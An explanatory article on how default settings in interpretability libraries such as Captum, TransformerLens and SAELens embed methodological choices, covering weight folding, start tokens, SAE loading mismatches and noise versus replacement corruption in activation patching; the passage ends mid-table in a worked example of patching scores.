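# Methodological assumptions in the default settings of interpretability software

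## What a default setting is in interpretability software

A default setting is the behaviour software follows when its user specifies nothing. Interpretability software, the programming libraries researchers use to study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, has many defaults, and a good number are decisions about scientific method. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Captum*, the paper that presented one such library, that several of its methods depend on a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, which the user needs to choose carefully. If the user doesn't choose one, the code uses zero, according to *Integrated Gradients*, Captum's documentation page for one of those methods.

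Zero may well be a sensible baseline for a given model, but the code runs whether or not it is. The scores also look the same whether the researcher chose zero or didn't know there was a choice.

### Activations, the residual stream and logits

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The parts of each layer then compute further vectors from these. Every vector that a part of the network computes on a given input is an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process using the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token's position to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads add information from earlier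 positions, and feedforward blocks transform the information already at a position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum at the final position by a matrix that has one column for every token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the vector that meets the matrix is a sum, a logit splits into contributions from single components:

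logit(w) = Σ_c c(x) · u_w

Here c(x) is the vector that component c adds at the final position, and u_w is the matrix column for token w. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply just before multiplying by the matrix. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so many studies report a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in".

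### What the methods and libraries are for

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. The example in *transformer_lens.patching*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses two prompts. The model completes the clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", but does not do so for the corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the clean input and stores its activations, then runs the corrupted input, overwrites one activation with its stored counterpart, and measures how far the output moves towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the relevant computation happens. Because both prompts have the same grammar and call for a place name, the map does not show parts of the network that handle only those things.

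A related operation, ablation, removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zeros, an average or a value from another input. Researchers use patching and ablation to look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that together carry out a behaviour.

Several libraries support interventions of this sort. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, loads open language models and exposes their activations, so that the user can store, edit or replace them as the model runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced nnsight, which lets researchers write interventions as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, and run them on a shared server when the model is too large for their own machines. With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024),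 the user instead writes a configuration that names the place and type of the intervention, and can publish it with the model. AutoCircuit and circuit-tracer are libraries for finding circuits.

Feature attribution aims to score each token of a text, or each pixel of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version deletes one token and records how much the probability of the answer falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input value. Integrated gradients, the method behind the documentation page mentioned above, adds up gradients at points along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Captum collects such methods for PyTorch models of text, images, audio and video, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues named healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles as fields where people need reasons to trust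 a model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for reading the activations themselves. Single neurons mostly respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that models store more features than their vectors have dimensions, as overlapping directions. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation z as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the classic design, which Ferrando and colleagues set out, training minimises

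‖z − SAE(z)‖² + α ‖h(z)‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the original. In the second term, h(z) lists how strongly each dictionary entry, or latent, is active, and the penalty pushes most of these values to zero. A larger α leaves fewer latents active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active at once. SAELens is a library for training SAEs, loading published ones and analysing them.

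### Five ways of choosing for the user

A library's developers can make a choice for its users by setting a default value in a function's signature, building in behaviour that no argument controls, using a particular value in an official tutorial, removing an option, or supplying a ready-made artefact. Users will notice some of these much more easily than others.

A function's signature is the line of code that lists the arguments it accepts, and many arguments have a default value. In Captum's documentation as of September 2026, integrated gradients uses 50 steps by default (n_steps=50) and combines them by a rule called Gauss-Legendre quadrature. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE in version 6 of the library keeps 100 latents active on average by default. This type of SAE fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty. Users can look up these defaults and change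 them.

Some signatures state the default less clearly. Captum's gives the baseline as None, and only the text further down the page explains that None means zero. The signature for *Integrated Gradients* in Xplique, another attribution library, gives the value directly as baseline_value = 0.0. In pyvene, an intervention without the "subspaces" argument replaces the whole activation rather than chosen dimensions of it. Wu and colleagues also print the code they use to reproduce Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The code specifies a noise intervention but not the size of the noise.

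Other choices have no argument. The general patching function in TransformerLens, as documented in January 2026, takes the corrupted input and the stored clean activations, and always copies from the clean run into the corrupted one. A researcher who wants the opposite direction has to pass each input under the other's name or write a new function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes the two directions: copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse is a different test. Not every missing argument hides a choice of this kind. Captum's integrated gradients has no argument for changing the straight-line path between baseline and input, but that path is part of the method's definition.

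Official tutorials pass on values less formally. The sample training run in SAELens' documentation sets the penalty α to 5 and the learning rate to 0.00005, for a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a tiny one-layer model. The maintainers do not offer these numbers as general advice. On the same page, they warn that the library's default settings "may not be optimal for real SAEs" and suggest starting from the configuration file of a published SAE, which means copying values that someone else chose. A second official sample, in the guide to version 6, keeps the same α, learning rate and model but doubles the length of the text passages from 256 tokens to 512 without comment, although the documentation states elsewhere that longer passages make for better SAEs.

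TransformerLens also encourages copying. Its front page recommends a set of outside tutorials as "full of snippets to copy", and pyvene's project site had more than 20 tutorials in 2024. These tutorials make copying likely, but they don't show how often people do it.

A new version can also remove options. SAELens 6.0.0, released on 14 July 2025 according to the *sae-lens* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, dropped many training options. Some were duplicates, such as a setting for the layer number that another setting already contained. Others were real alternatives, including several ways of initialising the dictionary, and ghost gradients, a technique for reviving latents that have stopped activating. Version 6 also always scales the sparsity penalty by the length of each latent's dictionary direction, which SAELens' maintainers say is "always the right thing to do". They say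 they cut the options because new users found so many confusing and daunting, and because best practice had changed quickly.

Those are fair reasons, and a default can give less experienced users the benefit of its makers' experience. Still, a newcomer to version 6 won't find the alternatives in the code, and anyone who wants to repeat an older training run that used them has to install an older version. The same release also changed the default values of some settings it kept. It raised the default bandwidth for JumpReLU SAEs, in which every latent has a learned threshold, from 0.001 to 0.05. The bandwidth affects how training adjusts those thresholds, and users who had never set it were now training with a value fifty times larger.

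A person who loads a finished SAE adopts all of its maker's settings. The quick-start example in SAELens loads one from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The identifier contains the layer (12), the dictionary width (16k) and the word "canonical", but no sparsity level, so a user who pastes the line accepts one without seeing it. Settings adopted this way are probably the defaults that reach the most people, since SAELens' maintainers expect most users to load SAEs rather than train them. Before version 6, the loading function returned the training configuration along with the SAE. It now returns only the SAE, and users must call a separate function to get both.

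### Required arguments

A required argument has no default, and the function does not run without it. For example, the TransformerLens function that fixes the direction of patching for every user leaves each researcher to choose the score. The user must supply its "patching_metric" argument, a function that turns the model's logits into a single number. In the worked example in *Attribution Patching*, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A function that computes the model's loss would also work.

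nnsight requires the user to specify nearly everything. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher sets three neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to the value 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The 10 appears in the researcher's own code, where a reviewer can find it and ask why the researcher chose that value. Specifying each choice takes more effort, and it does not guarantee that the researcher has thought about it. A user in a hurry can copy the metric, or the 10, from a tutorial, in which case the tutorial has supplied a default.

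### Two questions for every setting

It helps to know what a default assumes and whether changing it changes the finding. Captum's default of 50 steps for integrated gradients, for example, assumes that 50 points are enough to approximate an integral. Captum can return a convergence delta that helps to check this. In exact integrated gradients, the scores of all input features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, and the delta is the gap left by the approximation. If the delta is large, the researcher can raise the number of steps and see whether the scores change. The choice of baseline is harder to check because the exact scores add up correctly for any baseline. Two researchers using different baselines can both get a delta close to zero and still disagree about which words or pixels mattered.

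## Loading a model: weight processing and the start token

The line of code that loads a model relies on several defaults. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights while loading them unless the user turned this off. The rewritten model gives every next token the same probability as the original, apart from rounding, but many of its internal vectors are different. This matters for direct logit attribution and for any SAE applied to those vectors.

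### The four steps

A transformer such as GPT-2 normalises the residual stream every time one of its components reads from it. For a vector r, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) computes

LN(r) = w ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / σ(r) + b

The scale w and the bias b are vectors that the model learned in training, σ(r) is the standard deviation of the entries of r, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The component then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias B. The fold_ln option merges the two operations by replacing W and B:

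W′ = diag(w) W

B′ = B + bW

The component's output stays the same. According to *further comments*, the TransformerLens project's notes on this algebra, it never makes sense to treat w and W as separate objects. LayerNorm now only subtracts the mean and divides by σ(r), and no weight matrix can absorb the division because σ(r) depends on the input. fold_ln also subtracts the mean of each column of W′ from that column. This doesn't change the product because a normalised vector sums to zero.

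The center_writing_weights option applies to the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and feedforward blocks. It subtracts the mean of each row, so that the entries of every vector they write average to zero:

W[i, :] ← W[i, :] − mean(W[i, :])

LayerNorm would have subtracted this average anyway, so the components that read from the stream receive the same input as before. The Llama and Gemma models instead use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so centring their writing weights would change their output. For the same reason, users who fold RMSNorm should switch off `fold_ln`'s centring of W′, according to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module.

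The center_unembed option changes the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. It subtracts from each row that row's average across the vocabulary. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. Centring makes single logits easier to interpret. Without it, a component that adds 10 to every logit seems to support the right answer by 10, although it has no effect on the prediction.

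The fold_value_biases option concerns attention heads. A head computes a value vector for each position it can read from, takes a weighted average of these vectors and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Every value vector includes the same bias b_V. The weights of the average add up to 1, so b_V comes through unchanged and the head adds the constant b_V W_O on every input. TransformerLens moves these constants, summed over the heads h of a layer, into the layer's output bias:

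b_O′ = b_O + Σ_h b_V(h) W_O(h)

Another option, refactor_factored_attn_matrices, is off by default. A head's behaviour depends only on products of its matrices, such as W_V W_O, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The option picks a pair in which W_O is a rotation, so a head's averaged value vector has the same length as its output. TransformerLens labels the option experimental.

### What changes inside the model

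| Activation | Option that changes it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, and every vector that a component adds to it | center_writing_weights | The entries average to zero |
| Output of a LayerNorm | fold_ln | The learned scale and bias are missing |
| Value vectors and the output of a single attention head | fold_value_biases | A constant moves to the layer's bias |
| Logits | center_unembed | All logits at a position shift by the same amount |

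Queries, keys, attention patterns and the activations of feedforward neurons stay the same.

Centring can have a large effect on lengths and angles. For example, the vectors (7, 3, 2) and (3, 6, 3) have lengths of 7.9 and 7.3 and a cosine similarity of 0.78, so they look closely aligned. Subtracting the mean entry of 4 from each vector gives (3, −1, −2) and (−1, 2, −1), which have lengths of 3.7 and 2.4 and a cosine similarity of −0.33. LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector whether or not it has been centred. Researchers who report that two components write in similar directions should therefore also report how they loaded the model.

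Folding value biases can also change ablation results. Suppose a head adds 0.2 to a logit difference because of the words in the prompt, and another 0.5 through its value bias on every prompt. Leaving normalisation aside, setting the head's output to zero in the original model removes 0.7. The fold_value_biases option moves the 0.5 from the head to the layer, so the same ablation then removes only 0.2. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* summarises the option as "Same numerics, fewer parameters", which is true of the layer as a whole but not of a single head.

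The difference disappears if the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, since either both outputs contain the constant or neither does. For the same reason, activation patching gives the same probabilities and logit differences on processed and raw weights, as long as both runs use the same version of the model.

### The reversal in version 3.0

Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April that weight processing was now opt-in. Earlier versions loaded every model into HookedTransformer, TransformerLens' own implementation of the architecture. Version 3.0 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the implementation from Hugging Face, whose software library most open language models run on, and adds points where researchers can read and edit activations. By default, the bridge loads the original weights unchanged.

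The main motive for the bridge was to support more models. Contributors previously had to reimplement each new architecture inside TransformerLens, and any divergence from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. The bridge supported 48 architectures at its release, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. TransformerLens's migration guide, though, describes opt-in weight processing as the biggest change in behaviour.

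Users can restore the old processing by calling enable_compatibility_mode() after loading, which applies all four steps. They can also keep using HookedTransformer throughout version 3, although Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. For now, the library has two loaders with opposite defaults. As of June 2026, the quick-start example in the TransformerLens README uses the bridge and stores GPT-2's activations without turning on compatibility mode. A newcomer who copies it therefore works with raw weights, while someone following an older tutorial gets processed ones.

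TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution, because raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions", and for studying the lengths of residual stream vectors. It recommends raw weights for generating text or matching the logits of the Hugging Face model, saying that folding changes the weights and the logits will not match. By the algebra above, though, folding LayerNorm does not change the logits except for rounding. Centring the unembedding shifts them but does not change the probabilities.

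Enabling compatibility mode overwrites the model's weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and users should not enable it twice. Setting no_processing=True restores the old activation names but leaves the weights unprocessed, so code that uses those names can run without the processed weights it used to get. The maintainers use this setting in tests to separate errors in a new model's forward pass from errors in weight processing.

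### Direct logit attribution on raw weights

Attributions computed with the model's original weights can be wrong because the function logit_attrs never multiplies by the learned scale w. In the June 2026 source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the function takes the vectors that components added to the residual stream. It subtracts each vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation stored from the model's run, and multiplies by the unembedding column for the answer, or by the difference between two columns. The result is correct if fold_ln has already put w into the unembedding matrix, but with the original weights w is missing from the calculation.

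A small example shows how much this can matter. Two components write x = (3, −1, −2) and y = (−1, 2, −1), and the model has no biases. The final normalisation has the scale w = (0.5, 3, 1), and the difference between the unembedding columns of the right and wrong answers is d = (1, 1, 0). The sum of the two vectors is (2, 1, −3), its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 2.16. On raw weights, the function gives

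x · d / 2.16 = 2 / 2.16 = 0.93

y · d / 2.16 = 1 / 2.16 = 0.46

Both components appear to favour the right answer, and x appears to matter twice as much as y. Folding replaces d with w ⊙ d = (0.5, 3, 0), and the scores become

x · (w ⊙ d) / 2.16 = −1.5 / 2.16 = −0.69

y · (w ⊙ d) / 2.16 = 5.5 / 2.16 = 2.55

So x pushes towards the wrong answer, and y accounts for more than the whole logit difference. The folded scores add up to the model's actual logit difference of 1.85, while the raw scores add up to 1.39.

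Raw weights are adequate for attribution if the researcher includes w by hand. The error comes from using them with a function written for folded weights. When the score is a logit difference and the researcher compares whole layers, fold_ln is the only one of the four steps required. The function centres the written vectors itself, and the shift from center_unembed cancels when the function subtracts one column from another. Value biases matter only when the researcher splits a layer into heads. The size of the error in a real model depends on how much the entries of w vary. If they were all equal, leaving w out would multiply every score by the same factor and would not change the ranking.

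The June 2026 code of TransformerLens runs this calculation without checking whether the weights are folded. A warning appears in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, under the function that looks up the unembedding columns, but a user who calls only logit_attrs has little reason to read that entry. *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge* (TravisHaa, May 2026) proposes a stricter function, which stops with an error if the user has not called compatibility mode. The proposal's tests compare the sum of the scores with the model's real logit difference, after allowing for the unembedding bias. This comparison is the better safeguard because a check for compatibility mode alone could let through a model loaded with no_processing=True, whereas the comparison would reveal the missing scale, as it does in the example.

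A related method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the documentation's example, a tiny model is given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". At the start, 4,442 tokens score higher than " road", and after the last layer only six do. TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for this method too, although the code does not always require it. When a user asks for all layers with apply_ln=True, the function accumulated_resid applies the model's complete final LayerNorm to each one, including w if it has not been folded, so the scale is also correct on raw weights. The results can still differ because the LayerNorm bias b is included on raw weights, but on folded weights it is part of the unembedding bias, which some researchers leave out.

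Tuned Lens, a library for a trained variant of the logit lens, needs the opposite setting. A tutorial for it loads GPT-2 with fold_ln=False because the library applies the final normalisation itself. A researcher who uses both libraries in one notebook can't assume that one setting suits every function.

Even after folding, direct logit attribution can misstate the effect of removing a component, because it keeps the standard deviation fixed at its value for the whole sum. If x were removed from the example, the standard deviation would fall from 2.16 to 1.41 and the logit difference would rise from 1.85 to 3.89. That rise of 2.04 is about three times what x's score of −0.69 suggests. Removing y happens to leave the standard deviation at 2.16, so its score of 2.55 is exactly right. *further comments* recommends treating the standard deviation as a constant in most cases, with more care when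 a circuit accounts for a good part of the residual stream's length. *Transformers don't need LayerNorm at inference time* fine-tunes models until they work without LayerNorm, and in those models the attribution score equals the direct effect exactly.

Later layers can also make direct logit attribution misleading, and no loading option can fix this. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al., 2024) reports that some heads in a four-layer transformer consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Direct logit attribution still credits the earlier head with its full contribution, because it measures only the direct path from that head to the output.

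### The start token

TransformerLens also changes the input. By default, it adds a start token, which marks the beginning of a text, before any text the user passes to the model, even if the model was trained without one. The documented reason is that attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no position is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first position.

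Without the start token, the first word of the prompt takes on this role. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", that word is "The", and little is lost. If a prompt begins with the name the researcher wants to study, the activations at the name would mix information about the name with whatever the model does at the first position. That position can be quite unusual. *Transformers don't need LayerNorm at inference time* describes fine-tuning models to remove LayerNorm with an added penalty on the gap between the standard deviation at the first position and at all the others, and reports that the penalty made training noticeably smoother.

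The default assumes that a start token is a good place for attention to rest, even in a model trained without one there. This is plausible if the heads respond to the position, but less so if they respond to the token. TransformerLens has made at least one exception. According to its *Releases*, version 2.9.0 turned the start token off by default for Bloom models, as part of a release that brought several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's library.

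Within the bridge, the default also depends on the function. Running the model on a string adds the start token. The generate() function accepts the argument that controls this but ignores it and tokenises the text as the Hugging Face tokenizer would, because, according to TransformerLens, changing the start token "can silently degrade generation quality". So a researcher could generate an answer with GPT-2, pass the text back as a string to store the activations, and analyse an input with a start token that was absent when the model generated the answer. Passing the tokens instead of the string avoids this.

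A more common mistake is being off by one position. Suppose a researcher wants to patch a word in the middle of a prompt and finds its position by counting the tokens in the text before it. If the library adds a start token to that fragment but the full prompt has none, the count is one too high and the patch lands on the next token. The experiment still runs, but the map it produces places the effect at the wrong word. Users can prevent this by setting `prepend_bos` explicitly each time they tokenize text.

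### Using an SAE on a differently loaded model

SAELens loads models through HookedTransformer and lets users set its loading options. The SAELens maintainers write that it is "often best" to switch off center_writing_weights, which HookedTransformer and compatibility mode both switch on. They give no reason, but it is probably that an SAE trained on uncentred activations also fits the model as Hugging Face distributes it, and so works with tools such as nnsight that don't process weights. SAELens can also load a model directly from Hugging Face, without centring. Two people using SAELens to train SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 can therefore be training them on different activation vectors.

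To see what happens when the loader and the SAE don't match, consider how an SAE decides whether a latent is active. In the classic design, it multiplies the activation z by a vector e for that latent, adds a bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Centring subtracts the mean m from every entry of z, which changes the product by

−m × (sum of the entries of e)

A latent with e = (1, 0, 0) and a bias of −4 has a value of 7 − 4 = 3 on the earlier, uncentred activation (7, 3, 2). On the centred activation (3, −1, −2), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the latent is off. Centring does not change a latent whose entries in e add up to zero. For any other latent, no single correction to the bias can undo the change, because the mean m differs from token to token.

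The code probably won't raise an error for the mismatch, because centred and uncentred vectors have the same number of entries. The researcher will instead see a larger reconstruction error and a different L0 than the SAE's makers reported. If the researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model, part of the extra error is harmless, because LayerNorm removes any error in the mean. But the latents that wrongly switched on or off still affect the result, and the latents are what the researcher wants to interpret.

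The mismatch is easier to fix when the SAE was trained on centred activations and the model has raw weights, because the researcher can subtract the mean from each activation and get exactly the vectors the SAE was trained to take. If the SAE was trained on raw activations and the model is centred, the mean cannot be recovered from the activations, and the researcher has to reload the model without centring. Raw weights are therefore more flexible for someone who uses SAEs from several sources, even though the attribution function in the same library requires folded weights. In HookedTransformer, a researcher can have both folded weights and uncentred activations by leaving fold_ln on and turning center_writing_weights off, because folding LayerNorm does not change the residual stream.

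The change in version 3.0 makes such mismatches more likely. An SAE trained under HookedTransformer's defaults doesn't fit the same GPT-2 model loaded through the bridge unless the user subtracts the mean or turns on compatibility mode. Llama and Gemma models don't have this problem in the residual stream, because RMSNorm rules out centring. SAELens stores the training configuration with an SAE on Hugging Face, including any loading options that the SAE's maker set. If the maker set none, the user also needs to know the loader's defaults in the version the maker used.

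## Activation patching: the corrupted input and the score

Activation patching gives the same probabilities on processed and raw weights, but its results can change a great deal depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. Libraries mostly leave both choices to the user, and several later papers and tutorials have adopted the corruption method of a single 2022 study.

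### The three runs

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model receives the original prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, it receives an altered prompt and usually no longer predicts the answer, "Seattle". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher sets one activation to its value from the clean run. The patching effect is the patched run's score minus the corrupted run's score.

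In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used these three runs, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. On 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single residual stream vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised this probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

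They then restored the outputs of feedforward blocks and attention separately. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring feedforward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

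### Corrupting with noise

Meng and colleagues corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. For every token of the subject, they replaced the embedding e with

e + ε, where ε ~ N(0, ν²) and ν = 3σ

Each entry of ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The value σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. Each run was repeated with ten different draws of ε.

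Noise of this size takes the input well outside the model's normal range. If the entries of an embedding average about zero, the noise raises their variance from σ² to σ² + 9σ² = 10σ². The new vector is about 3.2 times as long as an ordinary embedding, and nine tenths of its squared length is noise. No token has an embedding like this, so the model never received one in training. The method assumes that adding the noise only removes information about the subject and that the rest of the model keeps working normally.

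Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the form of the noise. With ν = σ, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to measure the effect of single activations. They also tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, and noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings. Both gave smaller effects than the original noise, but large enough to trace. The results stayed substantially the same when they also corrupted the token after the subject. All these checks used noise, so they couldn't show what happens when the corrupted input is ordinary text.

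### Corrupting by replacement

The alternative is to replace the key tokens with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts are ordinary text, so the corrupted run stays within the model's normal range. The replacement needs to have the same number of tokens so that positions in the two runs line up, and some subjects have no good replacement.

Replacement assumes that the two prompts differ only in what the researcher wants to study. It also removes less information than noise does, because the new prompt still names a famous landmark in a European capital. Noise hides that too, so a larger effect under noise could mean that a layer helps identify what kind of thing the subject is, rather than that the noise has broken the model.

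### Factual recall under both methods

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length. In one pair, the correct completion of "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" is "baseball", and the correct completion of the same prompt about Don Shula is "football". Each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%.

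They restored the feedforward outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly near layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but with replacement there was hardly any peak. Across different window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with replacement.

The gap appeared whether Zhang and Nanda scored the output by probability or by logit difference. They express logit difference effects as a share of the distance between the corrupted and clean runs, so the fact that noise does more damage and leaves more to restore does not fully explain the gap. Noise also gave the more pronounced peak in GPT-2 large, a smaller model of the same family.

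Zhang and Nanda point out that noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, though they don't claim that the noise results are "illusory or overly inflated". When they asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to add and subtract, replacement gave peaks up to four times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Dividing the effects in an older study by some fixed number therefore can't correct for its use of noise.

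The peak also depends on restoring several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda patched one feedforward layer at a time, they found a weak peak or none in the middle layers, whichever corruption they used. They then compared the effect of restoring a whole window of layers with the sum of its single-layer effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and scored by probability, as Meng and colleagues had, restoring the whole window gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects did for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers.

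Layers restored together as a window may do something that none can do alone, or they may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the result describes the window, not the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using a window only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Finding attention heads

The second main comparison used a task called indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier worked out by hand which attention heads of GPT-2 small carry out this task, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against a known circuit.

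They used 500 prompts and corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table lists what they found and identifies each head by its layer and its number within the layer.

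| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
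| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Four heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row, and all the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the cut-off, since a small change in a head's effect can determine whether it is detected. With logit difference, the results of the two corruption methods differ by only one head.

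Head 0.10 is a more serious problem. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice, which helps the model answer "Mary". With noise, it counts as harmful under both probability and KL divergence. Its effect under logit difference is also negative, but too small to reach the cut-off. With replacement, the negative effect doesn't occur.

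Zhang and Nanda found that head 0.10's usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly. The loss of this pattern fits their view that noise disrupts the mechanism under study as well as removing information.

They also found signs of disruption in the name movers, a group of later heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With replacement, the heads behave the same way but with the two names exchanged. With noise, they split their attention, putting 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

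The split is weak evidence by itself, because intact heads might also divide their attention if they received no information about which name was repeated. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they restored the clean values of the heads that steer the name movers. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the logit difference, the result was 1.04 with replacement but only 0.49 with noise. They still call their evidence tentative, and they suggest that noise explains the gap between the methods only in part.

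### Which token to corrupt

Replacement also misses some heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and score missed two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 10.0. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", five of the six combinations found all three name movers, but none found the heads that steer them.

The results differ because the two corruptions alter different information. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is repeated, so patching traces that information. Putting two new names at the start changes which names there are to copy, so patching finds the heads that copy them. A researcher who tries only one of these corruptions would miss part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn wherever the task allows.

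They repeated the comparison of noise and replacement on two more tasks. The first used 300 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. For replacement, they changed 45 to 01, and heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 stood out under all three scores, in agreement with earlier studies.

Noise gave a much messier map, although heads 7.10 and 9.1 still appeared on it. Head 6.1 helped when scored by probability or KL divergence but hurt when scored by logit difference. A researcher using only noise would have had to choose a score to determine whether that head helped or hurt.

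In the second task, a small transformer with four layers of attention and no feedforward blocks had to complete the documentation of a Python function. All six combinations detected heads 3.0 and 3.6, which an earlier study had identified as moving the answer to the output. The weaker detections again varied. Across these tasks, a researcher can trust a head with a strong effect under several settings far more than one just over the cut-off in a single setting.

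### How the score changes the result

Zhang and Nanda define the three scores as follows, where r is the right answer and LD is the logit difference.

Probability: P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

Logit difference: (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

KL divergence: D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)) over all tokens w, and it is zero if the distributions are the same. A patch scores well if it brings the whole output distribution closer to that of the clean run.

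A made-up model with three possible next tokens shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose that patching one component adds 2 to the logits of both cities:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "a" | Probability of "Paris" | Logit difference | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | −2 | 2.52 |
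| Patched | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.09 | −2 | 1.82 |

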